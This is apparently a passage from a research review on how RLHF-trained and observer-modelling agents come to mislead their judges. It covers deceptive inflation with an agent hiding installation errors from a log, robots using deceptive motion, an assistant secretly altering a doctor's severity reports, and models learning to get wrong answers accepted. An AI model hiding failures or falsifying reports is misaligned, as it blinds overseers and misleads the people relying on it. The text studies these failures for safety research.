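The best recent figures on length and formatting come from MultiPref, a public dataset in which 227 people judged pairs of answers. Ferrara and colleagues found that an answer with at least one and a half times as many words as the other won about 73% of the time (log-odds of 0.99). Answers formatted with Markdown, the markup that produces headings and bullet points, won about as often against answers without it (log-odds of 0.98).

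These figures measure a preference for longer answers, which may be only partly a mistake, because longer answers are sometimes better. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares ways of assessing the quality of outputs, associates about 66% of raters' above-chance preference for the better output with length. Its better outputs also tended to be longer by construction, and the paper warns against treating the whole 66% as bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing length from the reward made the reward model worse at predicting people's choices overall and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where length mattered to raters. Some of what looks like a length bias is therefore probably a reasonable preference for completeness.

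We also can't use a preference in the ratings to predict how much the trained model will change, although it is a reason to look for a change. DPO on the MultiPref judgments lengthened the answers of a small model from 289 to 385 tokens (words or parts of words), and those of a larger one from 310 to 378. Raters favoured Markdown just as strongly, but its use increased only slightly, within the variation between training runs. Yet the scores implied by the trained policy did favour Markdown. Ferrara and colleagues don't establish why the preference for length showed in the outputs and the preference for Markdown didn't.

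The evidence on agreement measures error more directly, because the answers that agreed were wrong. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers produced more agreement on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less on the others. Reward-model scores are only indirect evidence about people, but *Reward Bias Substitution* cites earlier work that found agreement with the user's beliefs to be among the best predictors of human preference.

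A rater may prefer a false answer because she finds agreement more polite or supportive, or because she shares the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared misconceptions have a stronger effect when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. If they are right, user feedback should produce more sycophancy than annotator feedback, but they haven't tested this.

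Confidence, the feature in the crash example, has the least evidence of the four. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where people compare chatbots, lists confident wording, length and emojis among the features that may win votes regardless of content, but it doesn't measure the effect of confidence. The 0.1 advantage in the example is therefore an assumption. Anyone forecasting how a real assistant will express confidence would need to measure that advantage on answers already known to be right or wrong.

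### Judges who see only part of what happened

A careful judge can still be wrong if she doesn't see everything the agent did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF with a judge who sees only some of the events, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whatever seems better given that belief. If the developers assume she saw everything, the reward model learns how good the events seem to her, and the policy maximises that.

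In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a toolkit for running computations on graphics cards. The judge reads only the log. The driver alone is worth 1 to her, the driver plus CUDA is worth 11, and the driver plus a failed attempt at CUDA is worth −4. The agent can also install CUDA with error messages switched off. A success then still appears in the log, but a failure does not. The judge dislikes hidden failures, so she values one at −5.

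When only the driver appears in the log, the agent may have stopped there or hidden a failure. If the judge thinks these equally likely, she values the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. The second and third columns below give each policy's average value in this case. The last two columns are for a harder installation that succeeds only 10% of the time, with a judge who is 90% sure that the agent has hidden a failure when only the driver appears.

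| Policy | True value, 50% success | As the judge sees it | True value, 10% success | As the judge sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install the driver and stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, logging errors is best for the judge, but hiding them looks best to her, so RLHF selects hiding. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. It occurs when the trained policy, compared with the truly best one, both looks better to the judge and increases her average overestimation (how far her estimate lies above the true value when it is too high). Here this average rises from 0 to 1.5.

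In the second case, the agent should install the driver and stop, but the suspicious judge would take the short log as a sign of a cover-up. RLHF therefore selects a policy of visibly trying to install CUDA as well, which will probably fail but proves that the agent isn't hiding anything. This is overjustification, in which a policy reduces the judge's average underestimation (here from 5.4 to 0) but leaves her worse off than the best policy would.

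Lang and colleagues prove that when the policy that looks best both looks better than the truly best policy and performs worse, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The gap between how good a policy looks and how good it is equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. A policy that looks better but performs worse has a larger gap, so it must have more overestimation or less underestimation. The theorem assumes unlimited comparison data and that the same events always produce the same observations.

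Hiding errors would be unattractive in the first case only if the judge were more than five-sixths sure that a short log conceals a failure. Once the agent has learnt to hide errors, a short log always conceals one. A judge who knew this would value the log at −5, and logging errors would again be the better choice for the agent. Lang and colleagues show that the gap between apparent and actual value disappears for any judge who knows the policy and updates correctly. The reward model can't make this correction, because its scores still reflect the 50% suspicion the judge had when she rated earlier outputs.

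In another of their examples, no level of trust in a silent log leads to the right behaviour. The agent has to install a software package, and the log is silent if the installation succeeds. Stopping early also leaves a silent log, without the risk of a visible failure, so it always looks better to the judge than a normal installation. Suppose the installation has an even chance of success and long logs carry a small penalty. If the judge is more than 30% confident that silence means success, the agent learns to skip the installation. If she is less confident, it learns to install the package with a long log she doesn't want. A coding assistant that only reports failures would face the same choice.

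Later work has mostly extended or restated these results. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) places them in a more general theory of what judges believe, in which standard RLHF again learns the value as the judge sees it. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes this problem from one in which the judge sees the whole interaction but mispredicts its consequences. For example, a reviewer may read every line of a patch and still not foresee how it will affect users next month.

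*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns the theorem into a bound. A worse policy can look best only if it gains at least as much from the judge's errors as it loses in true value. In the CUDA example, hiding errors loses 0.5 and gains 1.5. An auditor who can show that the judge's estimates are never off by more than 0.2 in either direction can conclude that the policy that looks best is at most 0.4 worse than the truly best one.

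### A biased judge in an evolutionary model

In the theoretical models so far, the judge's error is about the output. A judge can also favour one AI model over another whatever they produce, perhaps because she likes its style. *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment* (Mattsson, 2025), a two-page student abstract, studies this case as a game between two AI models. Each gives either an aligned answer, which serves the intention behind the prompt, or a misaligned one, and the judge picks the answer she prefers. Each cell below shows model 1's payoff, then model 2's, which we can read as their chances of winning the comparison.

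| | Model 2 aligned | Model 2 misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| **Model 1 aligned** | *a*, *b* | 1 − ε, ε |
| **Model 1 misaligned** | ε, 1 − ε | *c*, *d* |

When only one answer is aligned, the judge usually picks it but errs with a small probability ε. When both are aligned or both misaligned, her choice depends on other features, and *a* + *b* = *c* + *d* = 1. An unbiased judge has all four values near 0.5. Training follows the replicator dynamics, a standard equation from evolutionary biology in which a strategy becomes more common when its payoff is above its population's average.

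With an unbiased judge, each model does better by being aligned, whatever the other does, so both become aligned. Mattsson concludes that a strong bias changes this. According to the abstract, if *a* and *c* are both below ε, so that model 1 nearly always loses when the two answers are equally aligned, model 1 settles on misalignment while model 2 stays aligned.

The abstract doesn't give a derivation, and reworking the case from its payoff table gives a somewhat different result. But the claimed outcome follows if *a* < ε < *c* < 1 − ε. For example, with ε = 0.1, *a* = 0.05 and *c* = 0.4, model 2 always does better with aligned answers. Against an aligned model 2, model 1 wins 5% of the time if aligned and 10% if misaligned, so model 1 becomes misaligned and neither model changes after that.

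Under the abstract's condition, the best replies appear to cycle. If *c* is also 0.05 and both models are aligned, model 1 gains by becoming misaligned, as before. Model 2 can now gain by becoming misaligned too, because it then wins 95% of the time instead of 90%. Model 1 then does better by returning to aligned answers, which win 90% of the time against a misaligned opponent. Model 2 does better by returning as well, and the cycle starts again. Since the two payoffs in each cell add up to 1, the replicator dynamics should circle the mixed rest point without settling.

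However, that rest point is close to the outcome described in the abstract. With these numbers, model 1 is aligned about 6% of the time at the rest point and model 2 about 94%. The cycle has the same long-run averages, so the conclusion seems to hold on average, though not as a stable state.

The payoffs raise a more serious doubt, because they imply that the judge picks model 1 more often when only its answer is misaligned (10%) than when both answers are aligned (5%). A judge who dislikes model 1's style would presumably dislike it in both comparisons. If that dislike lowered the 10% to below 5%, model 1 would do better by staying aligned. Mattsson's model is therefore weaker evidence that biased judges produce misalignment than the RLHF optimum is, because its result depends on the bias disappearing when one answer is misaligned.

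*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) uses a different evolutionary model, in which the test is flawed. Each simulated AI model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has a score on an alignment test and a true value. Models that score well leave more descendants. In one version, a deceptive cluster of beliefs scores as well on the test as a benign one but has negative true value. When that cluster supplied 10% of the initial beliefs, deceptive beliefs made up 32% of the final population on average. Selection removed low-scoring neutral beliefs but did not favor benign beliefs over deceptive ones, because both scored equally well. These figures somewhat overstate the increase, because the 32% also includes beliefs from outside the cluster that score well but have negative true value.

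### In what sense the result is unintended

In the crash example, the developers meant the reward to measure quality, and the raters meant to reward good explanations. The mistake was to assume that the ratings measured quality. The policy that gives wrong answers 65% of the time is the exact solution to the problem the developers wrote down, so a better optimisation algorithm would only find it more reliably.

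No one can detect that mistake from the ratings alone. Ferrara and colleagues prove that a bias shared by all raters produces the same votes as a real difference in quality. If everyone adds 0.2 for confidence, the data look just as they would if confident answers were 0.2 better. More votes from the same people won't help. Somebody has to bring in outside information, such as which explanations of the crash led to a working fix, or decide how much confidence should count.

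As with the urn-model assistant, the result doesn't depend on any intention in the model. Lang and colleagues define deceptive inflation entirely in terms of the judge's errors and the policy's apparent and true value. Whether trained language models mislead people in this way is a separate, experimental question.

A developer can sometimes predict an unintended result before training by collecting prompts with known answers, scoring correct and incorrect outputs with the reward model, and comparing their average exp(*r*/β) at the β planned for the run. This check would have caught the error in the crash example. It would probably miss the hidden installation errors if the person labeling the outputs sees only the log the judge sees.

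## Agents that calculate how they will be read

An RLHF policy does not need an explicit model of the people who judge it. Much of the research on agents that do model their observers comes from robotics, where agents often communicate through movement rather than language.

### Legible motion

A robot reaching for one of two neighbouring cups is most efficient if it reaches straight. But straight reaches to the two cups look almost the same at first, so a person watching can't easily tell which one it is reaching for. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) separates two properties of motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what someone who knows the goal would expect, and legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can work it out early. The paper's experiments confirmed that the two can conflict.

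A longer version, *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014), gives a formula for the observer's inference. She expects the robot to prefer cheap paths. After watching it move from its start *S* to a point *Q*, she gives each possible goal *G* the probability

P(*G* given the path so far) = P(*G*) × exp(−*C* − *V*<sub>G</sub>(*Q*)) / (*Z* × exp(−*V*<sub>G</sub>(*S*))).

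Here P(*G*) is her prior, *C* is the cost of the path so far, *V*<sub>G</sub> is the lowest possible cost of getting to *G* from a given point, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula compares the cost of reaching *G* by way of the observed path with the lowest possible cost of reaching it. The more of a detour the path would be for a goal, the less likely she thinks that goal is.

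Suppose the cost function is path length in centimetres. The cups are 6 cm apart, and the hand starts midway between them and 12 cm back. After 3 cm of a straight reach for the right-hand cup, the hand is 9.4 cm from that cup and 9.8 cm from the other, so the observer is only 61% confident that it is going right. If the hand instead starts by moving 3 cm sideways to the right, the distances are 12.0 and 13.4 cm, and her confidence is 80%. This makes the total path 15 cm instead of 12.4 cm.

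Dragan and Srinivasa score a path by the probability an observer assigns to the true goal during the movement, with more weight on the early part. A planner that maximises this score exaggerates the movement, as animators do, without being programmed to. In their first experiment, people watched a video of a reach and stopped it when they thought they knew the goal. On a scale combining speed and accuracy, the exaggerated, "legible" reach scored 6.75 and the efficient one 5.73, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. The difference was statistically significant but small.

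*Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the approach to deception, with the robot using the same observer model to mislead. In the cup example, a robot reaching for the right-hand cup could first move 3 cm to the left, which would make the observer 80% confident of the wrong goal.

### Reassuring a suspicious observer

Someone who suspects a robot of bad intentions may care less about where it is going than about what it won't do. Rani, Caglar and Sreedharan (2026), in *Planning for Signaling in Low-Trust Environments*, use the example of a cleaning robot in a building where one room holds a safe. The owner expects the robot not to steal from the safe. They represent such a rule as an action that the robot must not take in a certain state, and define mistrust as the observer's belief that it will break the rule:

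mistrust = Σ P(π) × P(the robot breaks the rule if it follows π).

The sum runs over the policies π that she thinks the robot might be following. If she considers four policies equally likely, and one of them always ends in theft while the others never do, her mistrust is 0.25. A signalling policy is one that, on average, lowers her mistrust once she has watched the robot act.

Rani and colleagues find such policies by imagining a second robot whose only aim is to break the rules, and calculating how much it could still gain after each action the real robot might take. This leads to two strategies. In preemptive commitment, the real robot first gets into a position from which the imaginary one could gain nothing, for example by permanently shutting the door to the room, and then starts its own task. In legible avoidance, it chooses the actions least useful to the imaginary robot that still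 let it do its own job well enough. The cleaning robot would take a longer route to stay away from the room. A coding agent might use preemptive commitment by giving up access to a production database before it starts work, or legible avoidance by staying away from files that contain passwords.

Preemptive commitment is impossible if the robot can get back to the room from anywhere, because then no position rules out theft. Legible avoidance takes much longer to compute, up to 24 seconds on small grids where preemptive commitment needed less than a twentieth of a second.

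Rani and colleagues tested both strategies on 30 people recruited online. Each participant played a caretaker protecting a valuable item and watched three simulated robots that an unknown person had sent for an unknown purpose. One robot took the most efficient route, one used preemptive commitment and one used legible avoidance. Participants could stop a robot if they thought it might do damage, and they rated each robot on scales from 1 to 7.

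| | Efficient route | Preemptive commitment | Legible avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seemed to intend damage | 2.40 | 2.47 | 1.40 |
| Seemed to hide its intentions | 2.20 | 2.30 | 1.60 |
| Overall trust | 4.70 | 4.43 | 4.93 |
| Participants who stopped the robot | 13% | 27% | 7% |

Legible avoidance did significantly better than both alternatives on the first two measures. Overall trust did not differ significantly, so the study doesn't support the prediction that signalling would raise trust. Rani and colleagues also write that participants could predict the robot's next move better under legible avoidance than under either alternative, but their table shows a significant difference only from preemptive commitment.

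Preemptive commitment probably did badly because the robot had to approach the valuable item to shut it off. Participants saw a suspicious robot heading for the item they were guarding, and eight of the 30 stopped it. Participants seem to have found a detour more reassuring, even though a permanently closed door is better evidence that the robot won't steal the item. A robot that intended to steal it could also take the detour and come back later. The study included no dishonest robots, so it can't show how often legible avoidance would fool people.

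Both strategies are planning methods. They need a full description of the environment and the rules, from which they compute a policy rather than learning one from experience. Rani and colleagues present them as a foundation for the learning methods they intend to develop next.

### Why a helpful assistant might hide information

In an assistance game, a person and an AI assistant earn the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on, as in the soup and salad example. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the assistant would ever interfere with what the person observes when each of them sees only part of the situation. An action counts as interference if it leaves the person with less information than another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward.

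An assistant that shares the person's goals lacks the motive for concealment that Lang and colleagues found in RLHF. Suppose a CUDA installation succeeds half the time, and the person gains 1 by running an experiment if the installation worked and loses 2 if it didn't. Without a log, she would lose 0.5 on average by running the experiment, so she doesn't run it. With a log, she runs it only after a success and gains 0.5 on average. The assistant therefore switches logging on, even though the log will also show its own failures.

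But the assistant may still hide things when it knows something it has no way to tell her. Say she asks for a list of the CUDA versions she can install. The assistant knows which ones are compatible with her other software, but it can only remove versions from the list. If four are available and one is compatible, she has a 25% chance of picking the right one from the full list, so the assistant does best by removing the three incompatible ones. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games like this, every optimal solution involves interference, even though the person is fully rational.

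This is a fairly mild form of hiding. If she knows the assistant's rule, she can infer from the shortened list that the versions on it are compatible, which she couldn't infer from the full list. Emmons and colleagues prove that when we judge the assistant's whole policy instead of single actions, there is always an optimal solution without interference. If the assistant can send her a message, it never needs to remove anything from the list.

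An assistant may also interfere to find out what its user wants. In another example, she chooses between two computers, both built around ordinary processors. The assistant will later schedule jobs for her and needs to know whether she prefers machines with graphics processors. It can make one computer look as if it has a graphics processor and see which she picks. This is more than an omission, because it gives her a false belief about her options. The deception is useful only if she always picks what she likes best at that moment. A fully rational person could instead use an agreed code, such as choosing the first computer to mean "I prefer graphics processors", and if she and the assistant could exchange messages, she could just say so.

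Random errors in her choices are another reason. Emmons and colleagues assume that she picks the better of two options with probability σ(βΔ), where σ is the logistic function used in reward models, Δ is the difference in value, and a larger β here means fewer mistakes. For example, she might have to choose between two settings for a command. The right one is worth 1 half the time and 7 otherwise, and the wrong one is always worth 0. If she reads a full manual, she learns which setting is right and how much it matters. If she reads a short summary, she learns only which is right, so she treats the difference as 4, the average. At β = 1, she earns 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because the summary leads her to make fewer mistakes on the minor choices and she rarely gets the important ones wrong in either case.

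Here the assistant simplifies least for the people who make the most mistakes. Below a β of about 0.77, the manual is better. At β = 0.5, for example, she earns 3.71 with it and 3.52 with the summary, because at this level knowing that a choice is important prevents many serious errors. These results depend entirely on the assumption about how people make mistakes. The formula doesn't include the time or effort of reading a long manual, which is probably the more common reason for preferring a summary.

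| Why the assistant interferes | Does the need survive a fully rational human? | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| It knows something useful to her | Yes | Messages from the assistant to her |
| It wants to learn her preferences | No | Messages in both directions |
| She makes random errors | No, but any error rate can create it in some game | Error-free choices |

Most language-model assistants can send and receive messages freely, so the first two reasons should seldom apply to them. Human error still can, and it can justify quite drastic interference. Emmons and colleagues simulated a choice among five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The person sees the first number for every product. The assistant sees the second number for some products, and can only hide products. Suppose it sees two of these numbers and hides every product except the one that looks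 best to it. The person then gets a calculated average of 1.21. If the assistant hides nothing, she averages 1.33 when she picks the best product by what she can see, but only 1.00 when she picks at random. An assistant that believes she chooses almost at random will therefore make the choice for her, and if it has underestimated her, she ends up worse off.

### Compensating for a person's errors

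An assistant can distort information just enough to cancel out a person's error. *AI, Pluralism, and (Social) Compensation* (Swaminathan and Danks, 2024) describes a doctor who enjoys performing interesting surgery and so tends to judge patients sicker than they are. She works with a diagnostic system that is rewarded when the final diagnosis is accurate. Suppose a patient's condition rates 5 on a ten-point scale of severity, and the doctor habitually adds 2 to whatever the system reports. An honest report of 5 would lead to a diagnosis of 7, so the system learns to report 3, which leads to the correct diagnosis.

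In general, if another output gets a higher reward given what the person actually does, the policy that was best for an ideal partner is no longer best. The system would learn to subtract 2 by trial and error, even without an explicit model of the doctor. With such a model, it could work out the correction for a doctor it had never worked with.

The system's report can still be deceptive even if the system always subtracts 2 and the doctor always adds 2. In that case "3" has come to mean 5, much as signals acquire meaning in Lewis's game, but the doctor hasn't agreed to this code and doesn't know about it. A nurse who later reads "3" in the patient's record will take it literally and may give too little care.

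The paper's evidence is weaker than its basic argument. Swaminathan and Danks cite a simulated robot hand that learned to hover in front of a ball so that its evaluators thought it was grasping it, and a program that lied to rival players it had allied with in the board game Diplomacy. Neither was correcting a teammate's error. An appendix offers a signalling game in which deception is supposed to be optimal, but its solution includes a probability of 59/37. Since that is more than 1, the solution can't be an equilibrium as it stands.

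Swaminathan and Danks consider compensation permissible if there is good evidence that the person's values harm someone, if those affected would reasonably consent to it, and if the goal it serves is achievable and matters much more than the person's own. The system must also compensate no more than necessary and actively limit the side effects. They offer these as sufficient conditions, so compensation might be acceptable in other cases too. They acknowledge that the consent condition is awkward, because asking the doctor could make the correction useless.

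For a single doctor, the correction doesn't have to be very accurate to help. If she adds *d* and the system subtracts *s*, the diagnosis is off by *d* − *s*, while plain reporting leaves it off by *d*. Compensating is therefore better as long as the correction is less than twice her actual error. Compensating looks worse when the system has several readers. Suppose half the doctors in a hospital add 3 and half add nothing, and the system can't tell them apart. Subtracting 1.5 halves the average squared error, from 4.5 to 2.25, so training would favour it. But the careful doctors, who would have been exactly right with plain reporting, now rate every patient 1.5 too low.

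Compensation can also escalate. Swaminathan and Danks suggest that a doctor who keeps falling short of her own goal may adjust the system's reports by more, which leads the system to compensate more. On a scale that starts at 0, this eventually loses information. If she adds 4 and the system subtracts 4, all patients with a severity below 4 get the same report of 0, and she treats them all as 4s. If she finds out that the system has been compensating, she may stop using it.

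Plain reporting also harms patients who have surgery they don't need. The system could reduce that harm openly by reporting 5 and adding that the doctor's past ratings have run about 2 points high. If she overrates by mistake, she can use that information, and she keeps an accurate record that others can check. She may ignore it if she wants more surgery. A hidden correction might then protect patients for a while, but a second opinion would do so without putting false numbers in their records. Secret compensation therefore seems hard to justify when someone can inform or overrule the decision-maker.

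### When the model of the reader is wrong

All these agents depend on a model of the observer, and a good optimiser will find cases where that model is wrong. In the cup example, if the hand moved 30 cm to the right before turning back, the model would assign a 99.6% probability to the right-hand cup. A real observer would probably think the robot had broken down, but the model includes only two goals, and the detour is an even less efficient way to reach the left-hand cup.

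Dragan and Srinivasa tested this with 297 people by raising the limit on a path's cost, which let the planner exaggerate more. Legibility rose until the limit reached 40 and didn't improve after that, even at 320. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of the movement. Those who watched the most exaggerated version were less confident about the goal than those who watched the version with a limit of 40, and were more inclined to believe that the robot was heading for neither object. Dragan and Srinivasa address this by capping the cost, which keeps the planner in the range where the model works but doesn't correct the model.

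People also disagree about what an efficient movement looks like. Participants expected a simple moving dot and a human arm to follow something close to a straight line, as the model assumed, but they didn't expect this of a two-armed robot called HERB. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object and got five different answers. One expected it to move a single joint at a time, and another thought it would push against the second object for support. A planner might have to learn each observer's expectations separately, as Pan and colleagues' sender does with updating strength.

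### Whether language models adjust to an inferred reader

A language model has no observer formula, but the conversation contains clues about its user. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) describes earlier work in which researchers could read a user's apparent age, gender and ethnicity from the internal activity of a Llama 2 chat model. That work used conversations the model had made up, whereas Kearney and colleagues used real ones and asked whether such cues affect a model's answers.

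Researchers took 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots, and added the same question to the end of each. The questions covered medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and salaries, and the right answer never depended on who was asking. The researchers compared the answers that Llama 3 and Qwen3 gave to different groups. In some areas, the answers differed significantly between Black and White users, or between women and men, on more than half the questions. On political facts, the models leaned towards conservative answers for older users and liberal ones for younger users.

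With thousands of conversations per question, even a very small shift in the probability of a "yes" can be statistically significant, and about 5% of questions would pass the test by chance. For medicine and law, Kearney and colleagues chose the questions on which each model was least certain. The groups may also have talked about different things, so the models could have been responding to the topic of the earlier conversation rather than to an inferred identity. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) avoids this problem by asking the same question with different user identities attached, and finds that Llama 3.3's accuracy varies with the identity.

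Such variation may only reproduce associations in the training text, without any calculation of how an answer will affect the reader. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task to distinguish these two possibilities. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Nine facts describe the proposals, and the target is missing four of them. The target will choose the persuader's preferred proposal if it learns two particular missing facts, but will choose a different one if it learns all four. The persuader therefore has to work out which facts to reveal. In one condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and values. In the other, it has to find out by asking.

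When the target was a program that responded only to relevant facts, OpenAI's model o3 persuaded it very well if o3 could see the target's knowledge and values, but no better than chance if o3 had to discover them. Human persuaders did moderately well in both conditions. When the targets were people, o3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders, significantly so when it could see the target's knowledge and values. Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade people without planning around their beliefs, for instance through rhetoric.

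The gap between the two conditions suggests that what a model has been told about its reader matters a great deal, though models newer than o3 may be better at asking the right questions. A coding assistant with a reviewer's past decisions in its prompt might be far better at choosing what to leave out of a report than one that had to question her first.

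## Testing whether a trained model misleads its readers

Training an assistant on people's approval should raise their approval, so a developer learns little from seeing it rise. The assistant may be right more often, its correct answers may be easier to recognise, or it may have become better at getting wrong answers accepted. To tell these apart, a test needs to measure three things before and after training: correctness (how often the answers are right), human approval (how often evaluators judge them right) and the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers that evaluators judge right).

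Suppose half of a coding assistant's patches work, both before and after training. Before training, reviewers accept 70% of the working patches and 40% of the broken ones, or 55% overall. After training, they accept 65% overall. If they now accept 90% of the working patches and still 40% of the broken ones, their approval has become better evidence that a patch works, and 69% of the patches they accept work, up from 64%. If they instead accept 60% of the broken patches and still 70% of the working ones, that figure falls to 54%. The overall approval and correctness rates are the same in both cases, so a developer who tracked only those rates would miss the difference.

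The false positive rate can also rise without any answer becoming more convincing. Say an assistant makes 50 blatant errors, which evaluators accept 10% of the time, and 50 subtle ones, which they accept 70% of the time. The false positive rate is 40%. If training fixes all the blatant errors and changes nothing else, the rate rises to 70%, although evaluators now accept 35 wrong answers instead of 40. Comparing the two versions only on questions that both get wrong avoids this problem.

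### An experiment with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025) was the first large attempt to measure this with people. The study used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage (about 5,000 tokens on average) and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem (34 on average).

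Wen and colleagues trained models of about 7 billion parameters with three rewards. Two were for question answering. One came from a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments, and the other from a more general reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. For programming, there were too few human judgments to train a reward model, so the researchers first watched how evaluators checked code. Evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, nearly all of them simple. The reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. Its correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators.

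People then judged the outputs on 250 questions per task. For question answering, 35 evaluators had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. For programming, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, didn't know which version of the model they were judging, and never saw the same question twice.

| | Question answering, task-specific reward | Question answering, general reward | Programming |
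|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate (questions both versions got wrong) | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Evaluators whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three runs. Evaluators' errors rose significantly in each, though only just for programming (p = 0.049), and with the task-specific reward their judgments were less accurate than chance. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the question-answering model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on those written before training, so carelessness doesn't explain the errors.

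The time limit affects how far these figures apply elsewhere. A 5,000-token passage is roughly 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. Evaluators had three minutes, so they had to skim the passage and rely on the argument. Wen and colleagues did not test more or less capable evaluators.

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. Its wrong programs could pass all three to five of those tests, while the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the tests supplied with the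 problem, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's, but the evaluator still accepted it. Training had rewarded programs for passing easy tests, and evaluators mostly write easy tests. As with the urn-model assistant, selection alone could produce programs that fit the evaluators' tests in this way.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained other models on true correctness and had people judge their answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the flawed reward. This suggests that that reward caused the effect, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

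### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on the experiment and found two serious problems in its question-answering code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward model scored arguments about a passage it never received. The model in training received only the beginning of the passage, because the code cut it to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it classified about 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to settle the question.

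In a rerun of the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read.

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the question-answering run that used the general reward. They gave both the agent and the reward model the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, and had the agent reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

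Wen and colleagues reply in the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong (2025) that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They say a judge without the passage stands in for real evaluators, who can't check a long article in a few minutes. They add that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they neither prompted the model to deceive nor explicitly rewarded deception. They argue that behaviour that emerges from an exploitable reward can still be unintended.

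The point about hurried evaluators has some merit, given the three-minute limit. But those evaluators could look things up, and their lack of time doesn't justify cutting the passage that the agent reads. The paper also presented its set-up as standard practice. The only sign of the missing text was an appendix table that omits the passage from its list of inputs.

The critique also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three runs and did not repeat the human study, so we don't know how the repair would affect the false positive rate. Their results also don't isolate the cause. In a further run, they kept Llama 3.1 and the new prompts but restored both problems, so the agent saw a truncated passage and the reward model saw none. Accuracy stayed near chance, as expected, but the original pattern of reward hacking, in which the reward rises while accuracy falls, did not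 return. Chandna and colleagues write that the reward hacking was "entirely due" to the two problems, but this run suggests that the choice of model or prompts also mattered.

The new prompts may have mattered because they describe a checker that marks any quotation that doesn't match the passage. A judge who can't see the passage can still see the mark, so inventing evidence becomes riskier. This is a guess, since no run tested the checker separately.

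Falling accuracy is also a narrow definition of the problem. If the reward rises while accuracy stays at 50%, the agent may still be getting more wrong answers accepted, and checking this would require human evaluators.

### Why a sender without the facts learns to persuade

In signalling terms, truncation kept the sender from knowing the state for most questions, so its choice of A or B couldn't depend on which answer was right. If both answers are equally likely to be right, every policy is correct half the time on these questions. The argument can still vary, and the reward model still responds to it, so training can increase reward on these questions only by changing how the output sounds.

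There was little accuracy to gain even with a perfect judge. If 12% of the questions are answerable, an agent that gets all of those right and guesses the rest reaches

0.12 + 0.88 × 0.5 = 56%.

Partial clues might raise this ceiling a little. The ceiling also weakens the control in which Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness. If that control used the same shortened passages, correctness could have improved by a few points, showing that the training code worked, while most questions remained unanswerable.

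What training can teach depends on what both sides have in front of them.

| | Judge can check the passage | Judge sees only the argument |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent has the passage** | Right answers, well argued | Whichever answer is easier to argue for |
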